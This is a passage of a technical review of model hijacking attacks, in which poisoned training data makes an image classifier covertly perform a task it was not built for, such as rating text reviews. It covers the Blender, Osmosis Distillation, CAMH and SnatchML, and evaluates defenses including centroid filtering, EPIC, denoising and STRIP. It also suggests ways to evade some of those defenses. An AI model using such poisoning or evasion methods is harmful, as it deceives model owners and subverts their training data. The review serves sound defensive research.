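As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these results or a later attack that poisons an image classifier to make it sort text. All the figures for the Blender therefore come from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, and most settings have a single number.

The closest related attacks don't make an image classifier perform a language task. Shi and colleagues hijack image classifiers through poisoned data, but their hijacking tasks also use images. In their review of earlier hijacking attacks, they mention an extension to models that classify and generate text, but describe none that crosses from text to images. Ghorbel and Bouzidi cross from one kind of data to another, using three networks trained to detect irregular heartbeats in electrocardiograms to recognize spoken digits. They don't poison any training data,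 and the inputs in both tasks are continuous signals, so the attacker doesn't have to turn words into numbers.

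## Later attacks that need fewer samples or allow more classes

The later attacks in this section loosen two limits that also apply to the Blender. Zhang and colleagues needed about 5,000 fused images, and their one-to-one label mapping allows no more hijacking classes than the victim model has. None of the later attacks makes an image classifier sort text, and apart from one small test, the hijacking task and the original task share a modality.

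### Fifty images per class

Shi and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned samples with dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. In their attack, Osmosis Distillation, the attacker builds a hijacking task into such a set and publishes it for model owners to use in fine-tuning.

The attacker first makes fused images with the Transporter, which is similar to the Camouflager. It has two image encoders, one decoder, and the same visual and semantic losses. The main change is its U-Net design, in which shortcuts carry fine detail from the encoding layers straight to the decoding layers. This probably makes the container image easier to reproduce.

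Next, the attacker cuts the fused images into patches and gives each patch a realism score, which is high when a pretrained classifier assigns the patch the right label. The formula also includes a "human observer", but Shi and colleagues use the existing label as the human's judgment. The attacker joins the highest-scoring patches for each class, four at a time, into synthetic images of the original size, so a 224 by 224 pixel image holds four patches of 112 by 112. Using one patch per image gave worse results, probably because it held too little information. Using nine or more also gave worse results, because the picture became too fragmented.

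The attacker then replaces each label with a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, such as 80% airplane and 20% bird. A soft label can describe a picture made of four pieces better than a single class can.

The last step, trajectory matching, keeps the hijacking task from getting lost in the compression. The attacker trains a surrogate network, a stand-in for the unknown victim model, on all the fused images and records how its weights change. Suppose the weights move from *a* to *b* over some stretch of this training. In the usual form of the technique, a copy of the network also starts at *a* but trains only on the synthetic images, which takes it to *c*. The attacker adjusts the synthetic images to reduce

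trajectory loss = ‖ *c* − *b* ‖² / ‖ *a* − *b* ‖².

The loss is 1 if the synthetic images leave the weights unchanged and 0 if they change them exactly as the full set does. For a single weight that moves from 2 to 6 on the full set and from 2 to 5 on the synthetic images, the loss is 1/16. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, the attack success rate (ASR) for digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs fell sharply, while utility stayed the same.

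### How well the small set works

With 50 synthetic images per class, the ASR was above 96% on hijacking tasks with ten classes and above 64% on tasks with 100. With 25 images per class, it was still above 84% on the ten-class tasks. The victim models were ResNet-18 and VGG16. Shi and colleagues also tested whether a set built with one surrogate, ResNet-18, would hijack other networks. The original task was CIFAR-10 and the hijacking task was MNIST:

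| Victim model | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 67.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.9% | 65.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.1% | 65.4% |

The hijacked model's utility of 68% on CIFAR-10 is low mostly because of distillation. He and colleagues report 88.2% for a clean ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset, so the hijacked model makes nearly three times as many mistakes. But the clean models that Shi and colleagues use for comparison also trained on 50 distilled images per class, and the hijacked models were never more than 1.52 points worse. This comparison suits an owner who has already decided to use a distilled set and wonders whether this one is suspicious, but not an owner who could train on the full data.

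The comparison with earlier attacks is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues ran the Chameleon attack and He and colleagues' CAMH with 50% of their training data, and report that both lost much more utility than Osmosis Distillation. Neither attack was designed for this setting. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, Salem and colleagues got an ASR of 99% and a utility of 89.2% for the same pair of tasks, which beats Osmosis Distillation on both measures. The older attacks' poor results are also odd because half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 photographs, which should normally train a better classifier than 500 synthetic images.

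Some of the success rates are suspiciously high. With CIFAR-10 as the hijacking task and CIFAR-100 as the original task, the attack success rate was above 97%, although He and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 correctly classifies only 88.2% of undisguised CIFAR-10 photographs. In another test, Shi and colleagues drew 200 ImageNet classes at random and assigned half to each task. One victim model classified 70% of the disguised images correctly but only 57% of the ordinary ones, though neither half should be harder than the other.

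Pretrained networks may explain part of this. The victim models start from pretrained weights, and the Transporter learns to copy features from another pretrained network, which may make the classes easier to tell apart. The containers may also have revealed some of the answers. The published algorithm derives each hijacking label from the container's label, so a handwritten zero would always be hidden in an airplane image. Each label would then be correct for both tasks, which would explain how the model can learn both from a single small set. If the test images also had matching containers, the victim model could combine clues from the container and the hidden image. A real attacker couldn't choose matching containers without already knowing the answers. However, Shi and colleagues also write that they paired the samples at random, and they don't say which containers they used in testing.

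### Few images, but a large share

The synthetic training set has 500 images for a ten-class task, a tenth of the 5,000 the Blender needs, and 5,000 for a 100-class task. But the Blender's images are mixed with the owner's data, whereas the synthetic images normally make up the entire training set.

Shi and colleagues tested what happens when the owner adds real images by varying their share of the training data from 1% to 90%. The ASR fell only slightly up to 50% and dropped sharply above 70%. If all 500 of the attacker's images remain in the training set, 70% corresponds to fewer than 1,200 real images, a small fraction of CIFAR-10. The Blender reached its full ASR on CIFAR-10 when 91% of the training data was real. Osmosis Distillation therefore needs fewer poisoned images, but they must make up a much larger share of the training data, so it suits an attacker who publishes datasets better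 than one who contributes to somebody else's.

Shi and colleagues argue that owners rarely add much real data, since a distilled set is meant to avoid using it. Utility improved noticeably only when real data exceeded 70%, so an owner who added a little would see no benefit and might not add more.

Carrying text would require changes mainly at the start of the process, though this is an inference because Shi and colleagues tested only images. The Transporter's second encoder would need a language model and an adapter in front of it, as in the Blender, and the semantic loss would need a target that can be derived from a sentence. The later steps operate on finished pictures and could run unchanged, but patch selection might be a problem. The Blender can spread the traces of a review over the whole picture, so a quarter of the picture might not contain enough of them. The realism score could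 also favor patches that look most like the container over those that carry the most text.

The model parasitic attack, which Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enjoy Without Payment*, also works through fine-tuning data. The attacker poisons the victim's fine-tuning dataset, and the resulting model performs an extra task, such as a classification task of the attacker's choice, alongside its own. Zhao and colleagues create the poisoned examples by searching for controlled changes to benign ones, guided by what they call a feature assignment loss. To carry text, the search would presumably have to aim for features derived from a sentence, and the attacker would need a way to produce such features for new sentences whose class is unknown, though this is also an inference.

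### More classes than the victim model has

Osmosis Distillation still pairs classes one to one. He and colleagues removed that limit in CAMH by adding a layer after the victim model's output. The layer takes the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for its own classes, and turns them into scores for the attacker's classes:

new scores = *W* × logits + *b*.

For a model that recognizes ten digits and a hijacking task with 43 kinds of traffic sign, *W* is a table of 43 × 10 = 430 weights, and *b* adds a constant to each new score. The attacker keeps this layer private, so everyone else sees an ordinary digit classifier. Neekhara and colleagues used a similar learned mapping to get 14 categories out of three ImageNet probabilities, but left the classifier unchanged.

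In CAMH, the attacker trains the classifier too. Each training round first updates the classifier on the original task, then uses the hijacking task to update the classifier, the extra layer and a noise pattern that the attacker adds to every hijacking input. The published algorithm updates the classifier only on the original task, but this must be an omission. When He and colleagues removed both the extra layer and the noise in one test, an MNIST model still learned to read house numbers from SVHN, a set of street photographs, and only the classifier's weights could have learned that task.

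He and colleagues report their results as ratios. The exploitability ratio divides the hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task by that of an ordinary model trained for it, so multiplying by the ordinary model's accuracy gives the ASR. The table does this for ResNet-18:

| Hijacking task | Original task | Exploitability ratio | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43) | 94% | 90% |
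| Traffic signs (43) | SVHN (10) | 85% | 79% |
| Traffic signs (43) | MNIST (10) | above 60% | above 56% |

The models kept about 98% or more of their original accuracy. He et al. say the ratio exceeds 85% even with four times as many hijacking classes, but the last row shows that this depends on the pair of tasks. They suggest that handwritten digits and traffic signs are too different for a model with so few classes. A larger network, ResNet-34, raised the ratio for this pair by nearly ten points.

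The extra layer's contribution is uncertain. In the test with house numbers on an MNIST model, ResNet-18 had a ratio of 92.2% with neither the layer nor the noise, 92.0% with the layer alone, and 94.7% with both. But both tasks have ten classes, so the test doesn't cover the situation He and colleagues designed the layer for.

They also reimplemented the Chameleon attack from its published description. Hiding MNIST digits in SVHN pictures worked fairly well, but hiding SVHN pictures in MNIST digits gave a ratio below 10%, no better than guessing. This gives some support to their claim that earlier attacks work poorly when the two datasets are very different, but the result clearly depends on which dataset is hidden in which. The Blender reached 65% on Yelp with MNIST containers, so plain digit images can carry hidden content.

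CAMH assumes a far more powerful attacker than data poisoning does. The attacker controls the entire training process, either as a contractor who trains the model for a company or as someone who uploads it to a model marketplace. Whoever deploys the model must also return its logits, not just the top class. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the training images, because no one else sees them.

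That freedom would make it easier to use the attack for text. The extra layer handles only outputs and could stay the same, but the attacker cannot add pixel noise to a sentence and would first have to turn texts into pictures, perhaps with the colored squares of Neekhara and colleagues. An attacker using the Blender might also use the layer. If the victim model returned its logits, the attacker could submit fused texts with known topics and fit the layer to the responses. Both suggestions are inferences that none of these experiments tested.

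### Using a model as it is

SnatchML, which Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues first released as *Model for Peanuts* (2024), requires no poisoning and no changes to the input. The attacker collects at least one reference example for each class of the hijacking task, runs them through the victim model and saves the logits. The attacker then assigns each new input the class of the reference whose logits are closest to its own.

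Suppose a model trained to recognize three emotions gives the logits (5, 1, 0) for a photo of Ana and (1, 4, 2) for a photo of Ben. A new photo gives (4, 1, 1). These logits are 1.4 away from Ana's and 4.4 away from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that the photo shows Ana. There is no fixed limit on how many people the attacker can distinguish, because each person is represented by a point in logit space, not by an output class. An attacker who can see inside the model can use features from an inner layer instead of the logits.

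The two best networks trained to classify emotions identified the 40 people in one set of face photographs with over 60% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The attacker could be the classifier's owner, such as a company that buys an emotion detector from a trusted vendor and secretly uses it to track individuals.

One might expect the method to work only when the two tasks overlap, as emotions and identities do, but it also worked on unrelated tasks. The table shows the accuracy with inner features:

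| Hijacking task | Guessing | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 | Small network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 93% | 58% | 80% |
| Identities in an emotion dataset | 1.1% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1% | 23% | 7% | 5% |

The untrained random network did better than the CIFAR-10 model on two of the three tasks. Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues explain this with theoretical work showing that random networks roughly preserve which inputs are close together. If so, some of these results depend more on the images than on the victim model. They compare SnatchML mainly with guessing and with models trained on the hijacking task, though comparing raw pixels would be a natural baseline.

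More classes make the task harder. In a test with digit classifiers and photographs of faces, accuracy fell as the number of people grew relative to the number of digits. However, one ResNet-9 stayed above 80% accuracy with five times as many people as digits. The attacker also needs detailed outputs. With an ImageNet model, the 100 highest logits were nearly as useful as all 1,000, but accuracy was lower with the top ten and lowest with only the top one.

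In SnatchML's one test across modalities, the three heartbeat networks identified which of ten digits was spoken with 23% to 26% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The correct digit was among the five closest candidates 61% to 64% of the time, but guessing would achieve 50%.

For text, the attacker would first have to turn sentences into pictures, and the distances between the resulting outputs would have to reflect the classes. Drawing each word as a square seems unsuitable, since two one-star reviews may share few words. Pictures made from a fine-tuned language model's embeddings might work, but the attacker could then compare the embeddings directly and skip the image classifier. This is again an inference, but it suggests that the attack with the fewest requirements would gain the least from being extended to text.

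## Detecting and removing the poisoned images

A model's owner can inspect the training images for poison, filter them automatically, change how the model trains, or check the queries it receives. Researchers have tried several such defenses, most of them developed for other attacks. The ones that stopped the hijacking also made the model much worse at its original task.

### Looking at the pictures

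Zhang and colleagues found that the Blender's pictures look better the longer it trains, up to about 200 epochs, but some noise remains visible. They suggest reducing it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell fused pictures from genuine ones and penalizes the Blender for those it detects. They don't report a test with human inspectors, and neither do Salem and colleagues for the Camouflager's pictures.

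The poisoned images are easier to spot by their wrong labels than by their artifacts. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, about 6,000 training images are labeled "airplane", and 1,000 of them are fused. If nine in ten of the fused images show something else, such as a bird, horse or truck, then 15% of the images labeled "airplane" are mislabeled. An owner who checked 20 random images with that label would find three wrong labels on average, and would find none only 4% of the time.

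The attacker can't match the containers to the labels, because the victim model could then predict the labels without using the text. Zhang and colleagues propose using containers that are hard to recognize, which makes a wrong label harder to prove, but a large batch of unrecognizable pictures might look suspicious.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily hide the poison either. ImageNet has only about 1,200 pictures per class, so adding 1,000 fused images to one class would make it 45% poison. The attacker could spread the images over more classes, but nobody has tested whether the Blender's attack would still work.

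Repetition could also reveal the poisoned images, because each of the Blender's containers appears about 50 times in the poisoned data, roughly ten times under each of five labels. Software that searches for near-duplicates might find these groups even if it wasn't designed to detect hijacking. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, and an attacker could respond by using more containers.

### The centroid filter

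The most effective defense against the Blender so far uses the mismatch between picture and label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied filters that compare each training example with the centroid, or average, of its labeled class. If *x* is an example, *y* its label and μ the centroid of class *y*, their "sphere" filter keeps the example only if

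‖ *x* − μ ‖ ≤ *r*,

where *r* is a threshold for that class. A second filter, the "slab", measures distance only along the line between the centroids of two classes. The owner might set the thresholds so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

Zhang and colleagues computed a centroid for each label from clean data and discarded inputs too far from their label's centroid. Across the six pairings of Yelp or Sogou with MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to chance, and utility fell by about 15% on average. A loss of that size would roughly triple the mistakes of a model with 93% accuracy. The paper shows the results for each pairing only in a chart.

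A good disguise makes a mislabeled picture easier for this filter to catch. Suppose genuine airplanes lie about 4 units from the airplane centroid, a certain horse lies 9 units away, and the threshold is 6. If the Blender changes the horse by only 1 unit, the fused picture must still be at least 8 units from the centroid. In general, for a container *x* and a fused image *z*,

‖ *z* − μ ‖ ≥ ‖ *x* − μ ‖ − ‖ *z* − *x* ‖.

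The visual loss makes the last term small, so the fused horse stays about as far from the airplanes as the original horse. This argument applies to distances between pixels, but a small pixel change could move the picture much further in a network's feature space. Zhang and colleagues don't say which kind of distance they used.

The filter would miss about 500 of the 5,000 fused images, those whose container matches their label. If these were the only fused images left, the model would probably classify each image by its container, which would give the right rating for about one review in ten.

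Zhang and colleagues say that the artifacts in their fused images don't make them easier to detect, citing their defense experiments. The artifacts may play no part in detection, but the filter still removes enough of the poisoned images to stop the attack. The images are hard to detect only for someone who ignores their labels. Running the filter on ordinary photographs with equally wrong labels would show how much of its success comes from the labels alone.

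The loss of utility may come from discarding unusual but genuine images. A filter that keeps only horse images close to the average one leaves the model few unusual horses to train on. A looser threshold might preserve more accuracy and still remove most of the poisoned images, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the results change with the threshold.

They also object that clean data can be hard to get. The filter needs it because poison can shift the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. With clean centroids, no attack they tried raised the error rate above 4%, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When they computed the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack with the same amount of poison raised the error rate to 40%. The problem would be severe for the hijacked STL-10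 model, where two-thirds of the pictures in each reused class are poison.

However, the owner needs only enough clean pictures to estimate one average per class. Anyone who measures a model's accuracy already has labeled pictures they trust and could use some of them for this.

### EPIC

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents a filter called EPIC that needs no clean data. It uses gradients, which describe how each training example would change the network. After a few epochs of normal training, EPIC picks central examples, called medoids, in each class and assigns each remaining example to the medoid with the most similar gradient. It then drops any medoid that has no other example assigned to it, and repeats the process every few epochs.

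EPIC is designed to defend against attacks that slightly alter about 1% of the training pictures, leaving their labels correct, to make the model misclassify one particular picture. The few poisons that make the attack succeed start from different photographs and pull toward the same target along different paths, so their gradients end up isolated. On CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate of one such attack from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%.

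EPIC lowered the Blender's attack success rate, but Zhang and colleagues report that the attack still worked in most cases. They tested EPIC on ResNet-18 models with Yelp as the hijacking task, and again give the figures only in a chart.

The likely reason is that EPIC drops only examples whose gradients are isolated, and many fused images have similar gradients. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, which are 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose that early in training, the network gives a fused horse a probability of 80% for "horse", 10% for "airplane" and 10% for "dog". Since its label is "airplane", the gradient is +0.8 for horse, −0.9 for airplane and +0.1 for dog. Another fused horse with the same label will have a similar gradient, and there are about ten copies of each container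 under each label, so the fused images are not isolated even if their gradients are far from those of genuine airplanes.

Yang and colleagues say an attacker could defeat EPIC by making the effective poisons form clusters. The Blender may do this without being designed to, so a defense that looks for a second cluster within a class might work better against it. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one such defense, activation clustering, cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 11%, with accuracy falling to 91%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test activation clustering on fused images.

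### Noise and denoising

The simplest defense that Salem and colleagues propose is to add noise to every image before the model classifies it. They expect this to weaken performance on both the hijacking task and the original one, but they report no numbers.

The researchers also tested the opposite approach, cleaning the pictures. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on clean CIFAR-10 data and passed every query through it. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 11.1% for hidden digits and from 73.7% to 18.4% for the CelebA task. But accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by 37.2% and 41.6%, respectively, so the models classified only about half of them correctly.

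Part of that loss may be avoidable, because the victim models were trained on sharp photographs but had to classify rebuilt ones. An owner could train the model on rebuilt pictures too, which would also remove some of the hidden content before the model could learn from it. Salem and colleagues mention cleaning both the training pictures and the queries, but in their test they clean only the queries.

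He and colleagues tried four kinds of denoising on their own attack, CAMH. The victim model was a ResNet-34 that classified traffic signs, and the hijacking task was to read house numbers. The table gives the accuracy on each task:

| Denoising method | Traffic signs (original task) | House numbers (hijacking task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Wavelet (removes weak fine detail) | 87.4% | 91.2% |
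| Median (replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors) | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Bilateral (averages nearby pixels of similar color) | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Autoencoder | 35.7% | 69.8% |

The two strong methods harmed the owner's task far more than the attacker's. This is little evidence of how they would work against the Blender, though, because a CAMH attacker submits house numbers undisguised except for an added noise pattern. The digits survive the wavelet and median filters for the same reason that traffic signs do. The faint traces of a review in the Blender's images might not survive, and a median filter would be worth trying because it lowers the owner's accuracy by only two points.

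None of these hijacking papers tests JPEG compression or resizing as a defense. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, so it might damage the traces. An attacker who expected this could simulate compression while training the Blender so that it learns to make traces that survive.

### Why a backdoor detector may miss hijacking

Shi and colleagues tested their attack, Osmosis Distillation, against STRIP, a method for detecting backdoors. STRIP disturbs a query strongly, for example by laying another picture over it, and measures the entropy of the model's answer:

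entropy = − Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all the classes. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 2.3 if it considers every class equally likely. A backdoor trigger tends to keep the answer confident despite the disturbance, so low entropy is a warning sign.

When digits were hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs, the entropies of fused and ordinary pictures largely overlapped, so STRIP couldn't separate them. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is robust, but also explain why STRIP was unlikely to work. Their attack has no trigger that overrides the rest of the picture. The model's answer depends on fine detail, which STRIP's overlay destroys, so the model becomes as uncertain about a fused picture as about an ordinary one.

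Salem and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler check that measures the entropy of the model's output for the unperturbed query. Entropy values for fused and clean images overlapped, so any threshold would have rejected many legitimate queries. The owner would also need examples of both kinds of image to choose a threshold.

If disturbing an image destroys its hidden content, an owner might do better to check whether the disturbance changes the classifier's label. An ordinary photograph of a horse should still be labelled "horse" after a slight blur, but a horse image fused with hidden content might switch from "airplane" to "horse" once the blur removes that content. This is an inference from Shi and colleagues' explanation, and they don't test it.

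### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any single example. At each training step, the owner shrinks large gradients to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise. A number called the privacy budget sets how strict the limit is, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

Shi and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a ResNet-18 on their poisoned set, with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. At the lowest, strictest budgets, the ASR and utility fell to the level of guessing or below. Both began to recover at a budget of 4 and were close to their undefended levels at 8. No budget both stopped the hijacking and left a useful classifier.

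One would expect this from a defense that limits the influence of each example, because the model learns the hijacking pattern from many images and doesn't depend on any one of them. In Osmosis Distillation, the model also learns the original task from the same synthetic images, so noise that interferes with learning one task tends to interfere with learning the other.

The result may not hold for the Blender, whose fused images are separate from the owner's pictures and much rarer on CIFAR-10. Private training is also unusually hard with only 50 images per class, because the noise has few examples over which to average out. Still, the method substantially reduces accuracy on larger datasets too. When Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman compared defenses on the full CIFAR-10 training set, a version of it cut the targeted attack's success rate from 45% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 81%.

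### Inspecting the finished model

In March 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that there were no dedicated defenses against model hijacking. Their reference list includes STDLens, which has "model hijacking-resilient" in its title but was designed for object detectors trained by federated learning. No later defense designed for the attacks described here appears to have been published by December 2026.

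*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) is the closest recent work, and presents a detector for a related attack. The attacker adds pictures of an unknown class to the training data under the label of a known one. An access control system, for example, might learn to accept a group of people it should reject. As in hijacking, there is no trigger, and the model's accuracy on ordinary test pictures can look normal.

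Their detector examines the trained model and doesn't need the training data. It uses 30 clean pictures per known class to find the internal features typical of each class. It then searches for an artificial input *z* that minimizes

*C*(*z*) + β *H*(*z*).

*C* measures how closely the input's features align with those of the known classes, *H* is the entropy of the model's output, and the constant β sets the balance between them. A low total means the model confidently assigns a class to an input that resembles none of the known classes. Such inputs should be hard to find in a clean model, so the detector raises an alarm if the search finds one.

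A model hijacked to rate Yelp reviews resembles one with five hidden classes, one for each rating, so the same search might expose it. But Yang and colleagues experimented with entire classes of undisguised pictures. A horse picture fused with a review shares many features with genuine horse pictures. The search avoids those features, so it would have to find the traces of the review without the horse. CAMH could be even harder to detect, because its private output layer uses the whole pattern of scores, and the victim model doesn't need to give a confident answer.

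## Why text is harder to carry than another image

Hiding a sentence in a picture takes more components than hiding a second picture, so the Blender has a language model, an adapter and a linear layer that the Camouflager lacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty only to language being discrete and images being continuous. Two other obstacles matter at least as much. Sentences vary in length and depend on word order, whereas an image has a fixed size, and the usual feature extractors can't compare a sentence with a picture.

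### Words are discrete

Networks learn through small adjustments, which only work on quantities that vary smoothly. A pixel's brightness varies smoothly, but words are separate units, and no word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "terrible".

When text goes into an image, though, a lookup table can replace each word with a list of numbers, and training can adjust those numbers instead of the text. Neekhara and colleagues use such a table, with colored squares of pixels as its entries. BERT, the Blender's language model, also starts with a lookup table, as do almost all neural text models, so the attacker can use a standard method.

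The lookup doesn't give words with similar meanings similar squares. Two handwritten sevens share many pixels, so a network that has learned to recognize one can more easily recognize the other. The squares for "terrible" and "awful" start out unrelated, and the attacker has to learn each from the reviews that contain it. BERT has already learned from large amounts of text that the two words occur in similar contexts, which is a good reason to use a language model when the attacker has only 5,000 labeled reviews.

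### Sentences have an order and no fixed length

Neekhara and colleagues pad or cut each text to fit a grid of 24 by 24 words. The words fill the grid row by row, so the word directly below another comes 24 places later in the text, while the last word of one row and the first word of the next lie at opposite edges of the image. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only nearby parts of the image, so they group some words that are far apart in the text and separate some that are adjacent. The vision transformer can compare any two patches directly, which may be one reason it did best on five of the six tasks.

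In the Blender, BERT accounts for word order before the text becomes an image, but the adapter then has to shrink BERT's output. For a text of 512 tokens, the maximum length, the smaller BERT produces 512 × 768 = 393,216 numbers, which is 128 times the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

This mismatch comes from the small images in CIFAR-10, not from anything about text. The 384-by-384 images in the reprogramming experiments hold 442,368 numbers, enough for all 512 embeddings with room to spare. (A 16-pixel square has 768 color values, exactly as many as one BERT embedding.)

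The text also has far less information to carry than 393,216 separate numbers would. BERT computes those numbers from 512 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Fifteen bits can identify a token, so the whole text takes about 7,700 bits. A CIFAR-10 image with eight bits per value has 24,576 bits, enough to hold the text three times. The attacker needs only the text's rating, and a choice among five ratings takes less than three bits.

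A picture has plenty of room for a review. The hard part is storing the text in a form an image classifier can learn from. An attacker could hide the text in the lowest bits of the pixels, but the classifier would then have to learn, from a few thousand examples, both to decode the bits and to understand reviews.

### No common feature extractor

The Camouflager passes the hijacking image and the fused image through the same image network, which couldn't process a sentence. The Blender relies on a trained linear layer to make the text comparable with the fused image. Neekhara and colleagues need no semantic loss, because they have the victim model's weights and can train the squares through the model.

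A linear layer can be enough to connect vision and language. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) joins a vision transformer to a language model with a single linear layer and trains only that layer. But the layer learns from pictures and text that match, starting with 595,000 captioned pictures, so it has a real correspondence to learn. The Blender pairs reviews with pictures at random. A picture of a horse has no inherent connection to a review of a bad dentist, so the linear layer and the rest of the Blender have to learn an arbitrary code that links them.

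Networks that embed both modalities in one space do exist. CLIP, which researchers trained on pictures with matching descriptions, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length with comparable entries. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) relies on this to train a classifier first on embeddings of images and then on embeddings of text. An attacker could use CLIP in the same way for a semantic loss:

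semantic loss = ‖ *C*ₜ(*t*) − *C*ᵢ(*z*) ‖²,

where *t* is the text, *z* the fused image, and *C*ₜ and *C*ᵢ are CLIP's two encoders. If the attacker left both encoders fixed, the target for each review would be fixed too, and training couldn't satisfy the loss by giving every review the same target, as the Blender's published loss allows.

Zhang and colleagues don't try this, and it might not work well for reviews. CLIP learned from descriptions of what pictures show, so its embeddings may reflect whether a review mentions pizza more than whether it deserves three stars or four. Its standard text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, while the reviews in the two-class Yelp data average 136 words. Still, the missing feature extractor is more a gap in the Blender's design than a fundamental difference between text and images.

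### The adapter on its own

The adapter's noise-like output, used without the rest of the Blender, worked almost as well as the full attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that turning text into an image is not the main difficulty. On STL-10, however, using that output alone cut utility to 46% with Yelp and 33% with Sogou.

The damage on STL-10 came from leaving out the disguise, so it doesn't show that the images failed to carry the information in the text. This experiment suggests that converting text to images is fairly easy once BERT has processed the text, although Zhang and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate that it is "not trivial". They don't explain how they trained the adapter for this test. If they took it from a fully trained Blender, it had already been trained with the losses that the test was supposed to exclude.

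Fine-tuning BERT matters more. Without it, the attack success rate (ASR) for Yelp stayed well below its usual level even when the attacker added more poisoned images. The victim model could evidently learn to classify reviews from the traces they left in the images, but only if BERT had first learned to distinguish one rating from another.

### One summary token

Giving the Blender only BERT's summary token removed the problem of length. The token's embedding has 768 numbers however long the review is, so the adapter had to stretch its input to fill a CIFAR-10 image instead of shrinking it.

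The attack success rate for Yelp fell from 68% to 22% with two encoders but rose slightly with one. Zhang and colleagues cite this test as their reason for using all the tokens, but it supports that choice only for the two-encoder version.

Varying text length is no real barrier because BERT can reduce any text it accepts to a fixed-size list of numbers. In the version with one encoder, 768 numbers were enough.

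The two versions' layouts may explain why only one failed. With two encoders, the text has its own compact code, and the decoder can reproduce the container without using that code. With one encoder, the first layer mixes the text with the container's pixels, which might make it harder for training to discard the text, though nothing in principle prevents it. Two other tests fit this explanation, since the two-encoder version also lost more performance when BERT was not fine-tuned and was more sensitive to the number of poisoned images. These results suggest that two encoders transmit a weaker signal, which is enough when every token contributes but not when only one does.

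### Why 94% doesn't beat 73.7%

With the Blender, a CIFAR-10 model classified Sogou articles with an attack success rate of 94%, compared with 73.7% for the Camouflager when it hid faces in CIFAR-10 photographs. Going by these rates alone, text would seem easier to carry than images.

The tasks are too different for that comparison. Word counts are nearly enough to classify the Sogou topics, whereas the score on the face task, which involves judging smiles and makeup, is only 80.0% even with undisguised faces. The Blender's ASR for sorting Yelp reviews on the same kind of model was 68%, so choosing a different text task would reverse the ranking.

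One could try to correct for this by asking how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling each attack covers:

(ASR − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing).

For Yelp on CIFAR-10, this gives (68 − 20) / (69 − 20), or 98%, and Sogou gets about the same. Faces hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs get at most 91%, but the exact figure depends on the share of the most common class, which Salem and colleagues don't report. CIFAR-10 photographs hidden in faces get only 61% to 63%, while handwritten digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs get 99%.

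Text still scores well after the correction, but the experiments aren't comparable. The ceiling for images is the accuracy of a victim model trained on the undisguised hijacking images, whereas the ceiling for text is the accuracy of a separate language model. The Camouflager's attacker used 40,000 poisoned images and the Blender's used 5,000. Most importantly, the Blender starts with a language model that the attacker has fine-tuned on the hijacking task. No part of the Camouflager has been trained to recognize a smile, and hiding a face is harder without having learned which parts of it matter.

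A fair test would fine-tune an image model on the face task, pass its embeddings through the same adapter and Blender, and use the same containers and number of poisoned images for both modalities. Nobody seems to have run this test, which could well show that a smile and a star rating are equally easy to hide once a suitable network has extracted them.

### Carrying the content and hiding it

Text is harder to carry than another image mostly because the attacker must turn a string of symbols into numbers that reflect its meaning before making any picture. Language models do this well, and after that a small adapter is enough. Without a language model, the attacker needs the victim's weights and many more labeled texts, as in the reprogramming experiments.

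Hiding the content lowers accuracy for images as well as text. Neekhara and colleagues lost 12 points from hiding it with ResNet-50 on two-class Yelp, and Salem and colleagues lost 28 to 30 points when they hid CIFAR-10 photographs in faces. The Blender lost little or nothing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared with its bare adapter. It has an advantage over reprogramming because its victim model trains on the disguised pictures and can learn to detect faint traces of the hidden content.

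### An image task in a text model

Zhang and colleagues suggest the reverse attack, in which a text model performs an image task, as an interesting next step. They expect it to be significantly harder because text inputs "are not continuous", so an attacker can't change them the way the Blender changes images.

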